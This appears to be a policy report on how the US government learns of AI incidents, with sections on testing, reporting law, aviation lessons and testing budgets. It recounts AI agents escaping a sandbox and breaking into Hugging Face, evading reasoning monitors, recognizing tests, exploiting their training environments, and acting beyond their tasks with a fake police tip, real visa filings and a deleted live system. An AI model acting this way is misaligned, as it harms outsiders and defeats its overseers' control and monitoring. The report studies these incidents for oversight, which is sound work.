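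A reviewer who trusted the model's stated reasoning would have thought it was taking part in an exercise. For this reason, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behavior in the company's own incident. OpenAI has a related problem, since it found that models in the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try.

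### Tracking trends in ability

Testers can see a known danger approaching by running the same tasks on every new model. This requires the least access of any method here, because testing released models is often enough. The center does a version of this with its ability score, which it used to place DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind American models.

Officials can use such comparisons to estimate how long they have before a new ability spreads to open-weight models. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. So if a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking ability today, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability in about half a year.

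However, trends predict sudden jumps poorly. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

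The range was easier than intended. Help Net Security reports that a router error let the models skip a stage, and that the network had no human defenders. But the institute also saw agents form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools in ways it had not seen on any earlier range. Hacking ability had been rising for years, so further improvement was expected, but when and how the models solved the problem was a surprise.

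### Watching models after release

Monitoring models in use can show what goes wrong when agents work with old software and busy people. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the same solution might have counted as a success in a disposable test environment.

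The necessary records belong to developers, cloud companies and their customers. Bollinger and colleagues think the most promising place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that uses one of these models has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning. But outside monitors mostly can't see this traffic, and an agent running on its owner's machines would escape this monitoring.

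NIST has written about the difficulty of monitoring AI systems in use, but no US agency is publicly known to monitor them across companies. UK AISI has begun to do this from outside the companies by analyzing 177,000 tools that AI agents can use. The tools indicate what work people are giving agents, which could help testers choose realistic tasks.

### Scanning public sources

Anyone can search public sources, and users may post something strange long before an official thinks of it. Bollinger and colleagues used 14 expert interviews and a literature review to identify 12 publicly or partly visible signs that an AI system may be out of human control. They rated two high for both feasibility and value: conversations posted by users in which an AI system deceives or manipulates someone, and work that goes far beyond what the task required. A project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has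 already documented hundreds of incidents from posted conversations.

According to the paper, public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested the list of signs against a confirmed case. Automated news monitoring has a different weakness, because it can detect an event only after a journalist has noticed it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that labels news stories as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), covers people who got into a restricted model through a contractor.

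No US agency is publicly known to search public sources systematically for unexplained AI behavior, although the president's science council is now studying AI risks.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. It's a problem for every method that uses a laboratory. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

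Test awareness can make a model look better than it is. In the replays of the July attack, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the reason may be that its written reasoning more often included remarks that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Models whose reasoning included such remarks generally didn't attack.

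But awareness can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified attacking by saying that its surroundings were simulated, so it might attack less when they are real. It was also unreliable at telling whether they were real, and once called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it so often identified them as simulations. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness just by raising or lowering a score.

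The usual remedy for secrecy is disclosure. For example, a court can order a company to reveal the formula behind a tool that advises judges on sentencing. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that if a model behaves differently under test, even full access to its weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. Rost was the only person who rated the institutions in the study, and the paper presents the patterns as hypotheses. UK AISI's experience partly supports the argument. Full access to Astra's written reasoning let researchers discover the problem, but they still don't know how the model would act outside the simulation.

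### Drawing out an ability nobody has named

Weak elicitation is harder to fix when the danger is unforeseen, because testers have no score to track. When they measure a known ability, they can add tools and computing time until the score stops rising. The July behavior appeared in long runs on hard tasks with an open internet connection, and a shorter or easier test might well have missed it.

Even with a clear target, testers may stop too early. UK AISI says its Zero Energy results show the minimum that the models can do, and that they could do better with better software around them or a larger budget. Souly and colleagues also treat their attack rates as lower bounds. UK AISI didn't measure how much a model could help a human attacker.

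### Models at work before any outside test

A developer's own staff can use a model long before an outsider tests it. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 came from agents in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. UK AISI concluded from that summer's incidents that harm may come from capable agents working inside a laboratory with privileged access, as well as from people misusing a public product. OpenAI now says models with Astra's hacking abilities need safeguards both during development and before release.

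US arrangements mostly begin after a developer's own engineers have started using a model. Neither the center's agreements, as NIST describes them, nor Executive Order 14409 requires the developer to show the government the model when that use starts, so even a perfect pre-release test could come months later. UK AISI has begun to work on the risks of internal use by attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to see what gets past them. The center hasn't announced similar work.

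### Harm that no single model causes

Most tests examine one model at a time, so they can miss problems that arise between agents. In a small example from July, agents reused each other's accounts, and UK AISI saw it only because several runs shared the same open internet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mainly Chinese contributors, argues that risks now arise across tools, workplaces and social networks, where they can build up and amplify one another. This is analysis rather than measurement, but it's plausible, because two agents that each follow their instructions could still cause a failure together.

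According to Bollinger and colleagues, operators check an AI agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A test of the model can't detect this, because the change is in the person supervising it. Finding such a problem takes reports from many workplaces, but the World Internet Conference study found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

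### Do broad tests still give early warning?

UK AISI's work over the summer is good evidence that testing can find an unforeseen risk. Its hacking tests, which had a different purpose, exposed deception of real people that the institute hadn't anticipated. An early version of the new test was ready for the system card that OpenAI published on 3 September, about five weeks after the alarm. By the end of the month, the institute had found that one clear sentence about scope prevented most of the attacks in the worst scenarios. Souly and colleagues believe that building tests from past incidents could work on a much larger scale.

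However, the warning was not especially early, because Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5 to a limited group of customers in June. The test also put members of the public at risk, which makes it hard to repeat. UK AISI now restricts internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. These precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the conditions that exposed the behavior. Testers have to simulate those conditions instead, and some newer models are better at recognizing simulations. The early warning that broad tests can give in the future depends largely on whether testers can keep the simulations convincing.

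Broad tests also work best for dangers close to the ones testers already study. A hacking test revealed a new, more deceptive form of hacking, but it would not have shown that office workers had stopped checking what their AI agents did.

The center's easiest improvement is probably to study its existing tests more closely. It could search its transcripts for unrequested actions, as well as for cheating, without any new access to models, but it hasn't announced that it does so.

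## How does the government learn of AI incidents?

The US government usually learns of an AI incident from a developer's voluntary report or a victim's complaint. No federal law requires AI developers in general to report unauthorized actions by their models, and California's reporting law did not cover the most serious incident of 2026. Officials sometimes learned of an incident months after it happened, mostly because the developer hadn't noticed it either.

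### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software from an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of the tasks were impossible. The agents broke out through a flaw in Artifactory and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the answers. They got in with login credentials that some of its users had exposed online, ran code on its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

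The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on Artifactory. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

- Late May: An internal team sees an agent using an early version of the message board and reaching the internet.
- 27 June: Monitoring software raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the hacking test but advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
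- 5 July: Artifactory has failed, and staff find that an intruder has had administrator control of it. They rebuild it, and hacking tests resume on 7 July.
- 11–13 July: The agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its own data.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day.

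Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Paganini (2026), citing Reuters, writes that the FBI knew of the break-in well before OpenAI realized what its agent had done.

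### How long did other incidents take to surface?

At least some dates are known for four other cases from 2026. In one, Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during hacking tests. Another involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the other two, Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, and one of its agents sent Philadelphia police the false homicide tip mentioned earlier.

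| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the government was told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | By 16 July, by the victim; any notice from OpenAI unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April; exact dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
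| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | By 9 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |

PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the dates for the Philadelphia case and describes one case in which an agent was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't work, so the agent found the real website and submitted the form there. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that Anthropic discovered both the visa applications and the tip in late September.

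In the Philadelphia case, 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the police, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the call forward by only six days. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it to its own agents and then one day to tell the public, so a stricter deadline would have made almost no difference.

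The delay in the Medicare case was 84 days. Without knowing when the developer found out about the incident, outsiders cannot determine whether it took too long to notice the incident or to report it.

Anthropic found most of its less serious cases, such as the visa applications, because it chose to extend its transcript search from hacking tests to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. A company that hadn't done so would have had none of these cases to report, and might never have learned of them.

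### What did federal law require?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 comes closest to a general federal reporting requirement. Once a final rule takes effect, it will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the law's October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

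Even with a final rule, the law would be poorly suited to these cases because it requires the company that suffers the incident to report it. Hugging Face might have had to report the July attack. OpenAI might also have had to report as a victim, because its own agents took control of parts of its research systems. The law would not cover the false tip or the visa applications, because neither involved breaking into anything.

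Other federal reporting duties are narrower. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but OpenAI was a private company. Defense contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects systems holding certain defense information, which a research sandbox would not normally contain.

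The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary, but after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House Super Intelligence Force called notification and repair a national security duty and "not optional". It did not explain how it would check compliance or what penalty a company would face, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A statement from a task force can't create a legal duty by itself. Hindustan Times reports that the Force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report breaches, which suggests that officials don't think existing law does.

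### What do California and New York require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check.

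New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, define a "critical safety incident" identically. Put simply, it is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
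- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

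| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

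If an AI incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in California must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Nobody died or was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the fourth category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena think it arguably didn't. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. The test was for hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so the attack arguably met the condition that the behavior occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the attack did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass injury.

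California reached the same conclusion. On 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, a Cal OES official told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. As Arnold and Llerena argue, incident reports are meant to give officials the facts, so a law works badly if someone must know those facts before deciding whether to report.

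The state wouldn't necessarily learn much from an incident report either. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, California's form requires four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Even OpenAI's 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack leaves questions unanswered.

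California collects two other kinds of information that could reveal an unforeseen risk. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reach officials well before a model's release, but they cover only what the developer chose to assess.

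The federal government may learn of some incidents from California. The state can share incident reports with it but doesn't have to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use, which they consider among the most likely sources of information about national security risks.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own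 without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether that condition was met, too.

### Who investigated afterward?

After the Hugging Face attack, several parts of the government asked OpenAI for more information. On 31 July, members of the House Homeland Security Committee requested a briefing. In their letter, they expressed concern about the attack and OpenAI's apparent failure to detect it in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

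Two senators followed with questions in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He complained that the company had redacted many important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about earlier containment failures and the limits OpenAI had placed on independent investigators, TechSpot reports. A company can legally ignore a senator's letter, but a committee can follow up with a subpoena.

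The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents more easily. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. FTC investigations usually examine whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Such an investigation could find that a developer exaggerated its safety precautions without explaining why 700 agents joined an attack.

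The most relevant expertise came from outside government. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI controlled their access and could redact their 91-page report. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

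OpenAI also limited the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while they give the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. Government officials who want to know why OpenAI missed the early signs would have to rely mainly on the company's own account.

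METR wants more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. These steps are relevant to a computer break-in because its cause may lie in the models' training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Investigators who looked only at the network logs would have seen how the agents got out but missed this.

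### How does aviation learn from accidents and near misses?

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

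In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from the reports and warn the industry about hazards. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it involves a crime or accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days also generally avoids a penalty for it.

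The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates airline accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. It publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. People suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence.

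Aviation has a short list of events that companies must report immediately, and a protected channel for reporting everything else. With a similar channel for AI, the OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet in May might have sent a warning.

The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA can protect a pilot by removing a few details from a report, because thousands of other pilots fly similar routes. Only a few companies build frontier models, so removing OpenAI's name from a report about 1,200 agents and an improvised message board would do little to hide which company was involved. Protecting individual engineers might be easier, since a large laboratory has many of them. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than airliner crashes, because the evidence can sit unread in a log for months.

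### What would the federal proposals change?

The Super Intelligence Force is working on how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The Force's report to the president is due around 12 February 2027.

S. 5601, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report security incidents. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

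#### What to report

According to The Vanguard USA, the Senate bill S. 5601 would require some of the Defense Department's AI suppliers to report incidents affecting the security of their models, such as espionage, theft and sabotage. They would report these when they bid for a contract and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The bill covers companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

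Most of this concerns what outsiders or disloyal employees might do to a model, but in most of the 2026 incidents a model's actions affected outsiders. The 72-hour duty is broader. It covers any "information, incident or development" and might have covered the Hugging Face attack, but 20 incomplete visa applications would be hard to count as an acute national security risk.

Linking the duty to Pentagon contracts also leaves gaps. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements with eight companies because of its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The duty could still cover Anthropic through other contracts, but whether the government learns of a dangerous incident shouldn't depend on whether the company involved sells to the Pentagon.

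The "SI control incident" in the October guidance, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits on its own initiative, seems a better starting point. It covers the Hugging Face attack and doesn't require anyone to be injured. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the duty to report on how much a report would change officials' understanding of the risk. They would include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, or show a failure of safety measures. This is the only one of these definitions aimed at unforeseen risks, but companies could dispute what was unexpected. A workable law would probably need a fixed list of events plus a general category for unexpected ones.

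#### Near misses and deadlines

In the Hugging Face case, requiring companies to report near misses would have mattered more than setting a short deadline. OpenAI's staff traced the June alert to its hacking test on or soon after 27 June. If OpenAI had been required to report the event within 72 hours, the government could have known by about 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack.

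An agency that received similar notices from several developers could notice a pattern that no single developer could see. An early report of this one incident might still have changed nothing. OpenAI's own responders saw the activity and let the test continue, and an official reading a short notice might have agreed with them.

A deadline should also allow for how little a company knows at first. When rapid reporting would interfere with containing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller account once the problem is over. Companies could include less urgent events in periodic reports. Deadlines that start at discovery still have the weakness the Philadelphia case exposed, so a reporting law would also need a minimum duty to search for incidents. None of the federal proposals is publicly known to include such a duty.

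#### Confidentiality and liability

Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. He also asked for a "candid and comprehensive" exchange between companies and government. Policing companies conflicts to some extent with having a candid exchange with them, as the FAA discovered in 1975.

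The reaction to the visa applications may have made other companies more cautious. Anthropic found the applications itself, reported them and published an account. The Force responded by calling the cases unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The public rebuke was understandable after months of delay, but a lawyer at another AI company might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents.

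Congress could protect AI incident reports without excusing the conduct they describe. The 2022 cyber reporting law takes roughly this approach. It exempts reports from public records requests and bars regulators from punishing a company based solely on what it reported. Victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring cases with other evidence. Similar protection for AI incident reports would give companies less reason to stay silent, and Hugging Face would keep any claim it had against OpenAI.

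Keeping an incident confidential can leave other companies and the public without a warning they need. After the Hugging Face attack, outside experts asked useful questions about the sandbox, the instructions to the agents and the speed of the response. NASA publishes the hazard but withholds the name. An AI agency could at least tell other developers which software flaw the agents had exploited.

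#### Who analyzes the reports and investigates

Cal OES is an emergency management agency, so it would probably need outside help to interpret an AI agent's reasoning. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has the technical staff for this and, like NASA in aviation, can't punish the companies that report to it. But its parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June, so companies might want firm limits on what the center could share with the rest of the department.

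The reports also need to reach people who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing information with close allies, which matters when an American company's AI agents affect a system abroad.

The ROOT CAUSE Act deals with investigation rather than reporting. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would examine major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, to determine their causes and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. It couldn't regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

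The board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act would closely resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, except that it would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) instead of being independent. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. That board had no law of its own to protect it. The new board would have one, but it might still find it awkward to investigate a failure by CISA.

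The board would also start with major cyber incidents, so it would probably investigate something like the Hugging Face attack but not the false tip in Philadelphia. If an AI system caused serious harm without hacking anything, there might be no federal body to investigate it.

### Would a broad duty produce too many reports?

AI agents often break small rules, so a broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm the officials who read the reports, and they could easily miss an important warning. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a month, one in 1,000 involved an unauthorized action, and each had to be reported separately, the government would receive 1,000 reports a month from that company alone.

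This is a good argument against reporting every event separately, but a weaker one against a broad duty to report. NASA's aviation program handles roughly 100,000 reports a year by screening them and looking for patterns. Developers could report common, minor events as totals, with a few examples, and send immediate notices only for events that affected outsiders or defeated a security control. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have limited power to adjust the categories, so it could stop collecting detailed reports on a type of failure it already understood.

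A duty to report can also lead companies to write less down. If a company must report what its risk assessments find but no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. Employees may avoid putting suspicions in writing, and lawyers may edit a report until it is accurate but useless. A voluntary system avoids some of this because the people who report want to help.

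Voluntary disclosure in 2026 produced uneven information. OpenAI published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack, while important dates in the Medicare case remain unknown. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that disclose voluntarily also attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring all companies to meet the same minimum standard of disclosure would reduce that disadvantage.

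Officials would have to be careful about comparing developers by the number of incidents they report. A developer that searches millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches a few hundred, even if its models behave better. If the government required each developer to state how many transcripts it had searched and how, officials could at least tell a low incident rate from a superficial search.

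## How do US money, staff and partnerships compare with those of other countries?

The United States spends about $10 million a year on its AI testing center, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, although most of the leading developers are American. Unlike the American and British bodies, the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to make developers submit to an evaluation. The United States helped found an international network of testing institutes but did not take part in at least two of the network's joint exercises.

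### Are the budget figures right?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for the center. The center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

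NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the center's existing budget as $11 million. NIST doesn't explain the extra million, but its figure for all its AI work is also $1 million above the congressional minimum, so the same $1 million may account for both differences.

Neither figure covers everything the government spends on testing AI, and nobody has published a total. Both leave out the rest of NIST's AI research, the specialists other agencies lend to the TRAINS Taskforce, and any secret spending by the NSA and the Energy Department.

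The British figure is less certain. The Associated Press's ratio implies about $80 million a year, close to the £66 million (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) that UK AISI has given as its budget. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says the UK institute has "almost six times" the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Neither outlet explains its calculation, so a fair range for the UK institute's funding is six to nine times the center's.

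The two budgets also pay for somewhat different things. If UK AISI has six times the money and three times the staff, it spends about twice as much per employee. British civil servants aren't paid twice as much as American ones, so much of the difference probably goes to computing and grants for outside researchers.

Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The US center's budget is much closer to Canada's than to Britain's.

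### What the center might get in 2027

The administration wants to more than double the center's budget. In its submission, NIST requests $27 million, an increase of $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the total as $28 million instead. The difference seems to come from an inflation adjustment. The submission lists a $16.053 million increase for the center separately from a $0.947 million inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, and the two add up to exactly the $17 million that Gates and Szakal show.

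The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Biotechnology would lose 35% of its base budget, and cybersecurity and privacy would lose about 5%. The center tests models for biological and hacking risks, so it could gain testers while NIST loses some of the scientists those testers would want to consult.

House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration requested. Gates and Szakal don't give a separate House figure for the center. Under the House total, the center could get its full increase only if other NIST programs were cut about as deeply as the administration wants.

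A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. The committee approved the bill in June and put off the funding question, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

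| Budget | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The center, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Received |
| The center, 2027 request | $27 million or $28 million | Congress had not passed it when the fiscal year began |
| The center under H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Authorization only; approved in committee |
| Obernolte's estimate of the center's needs | About $100 million | Amendment withdrawn |
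| UK AISI | About $60 million to $86 million | Estimates from press reports and the institute's own figure |

Congress had not passed any regular 2027 spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year began. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that keeps military construction programs at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December. Stopgap laws usually keep most agencies near the previous year's funding, so the center's budget is probably still about $10 million.

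### What does $10 million buy?

The budget submission gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the center's staff costs. NIST wants to add 34 positions, with an average salary of about $145,500. In its figures, benefits add another 37%, so one employee costs about

$145,500 × 1.37 ≈ $199,000 a year.

The center's $10 million budget could pay about 50 people if it all went to staff, but the center also needs computers, contractors and equipment. A full year of the 34 new employees would cost about $6.8 million, or 42% of the requested increase. If the center spends the same share of its current budget on staff, it can pay about 21 people. It may well have more people than that, since other agencies lend it staff.

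The cost of computing depends mainly on how long the tasks are. Suppose the center compared five models on ten simulated networks, with 40 attempts each, enough to detect a fairly large difference between two models. That is 2,000 runs. At $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network, the evaluation would cost

2,000 × $168 = $336,000,

or about 3% of the center's yearly budget.

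Longer tasks could cost far more. If each run of a week-long task used 2 billion tokens at an average price of $1 per million tokens, 2,000 runs would cost $4 million. The center could afford this about once a year if it did little else.

Building the tests is also expensive. UK AISI hasn't said how many people built its hardest network, but five people working for five months would cost about $415,000 at the American staff cost above. Ten such networks would cost over $4 million, about 12 times the computing bill for the shorter evaluation. Testers also have to keep building new tests because new models make the old ones too easy.

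NIST expects to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 with its current budget, or eight with the increase. By 2029 it expects five, or 12 with the increase. These targets seem achievable, since the center published three reports in the first seven months of 2026. But a larger budget won't lead to more published reports if officials block them. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June, although two on Chinese models appeared in July.

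The extra money would mostly fund work on risks that testers can already describe. NIST says the increase is for work on hacking, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. It also mentions testing in "dynamic and unpredictable real-world environments", which could include testing how AI agents behave. But none of the 34 job titles is for an incident analyst or investigator, so the center would have to assign that work to its general research staff.

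### Pay, hiring and clearances

The highest salary among the new positions is $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit people for "tours of duty", limited periods of government work.

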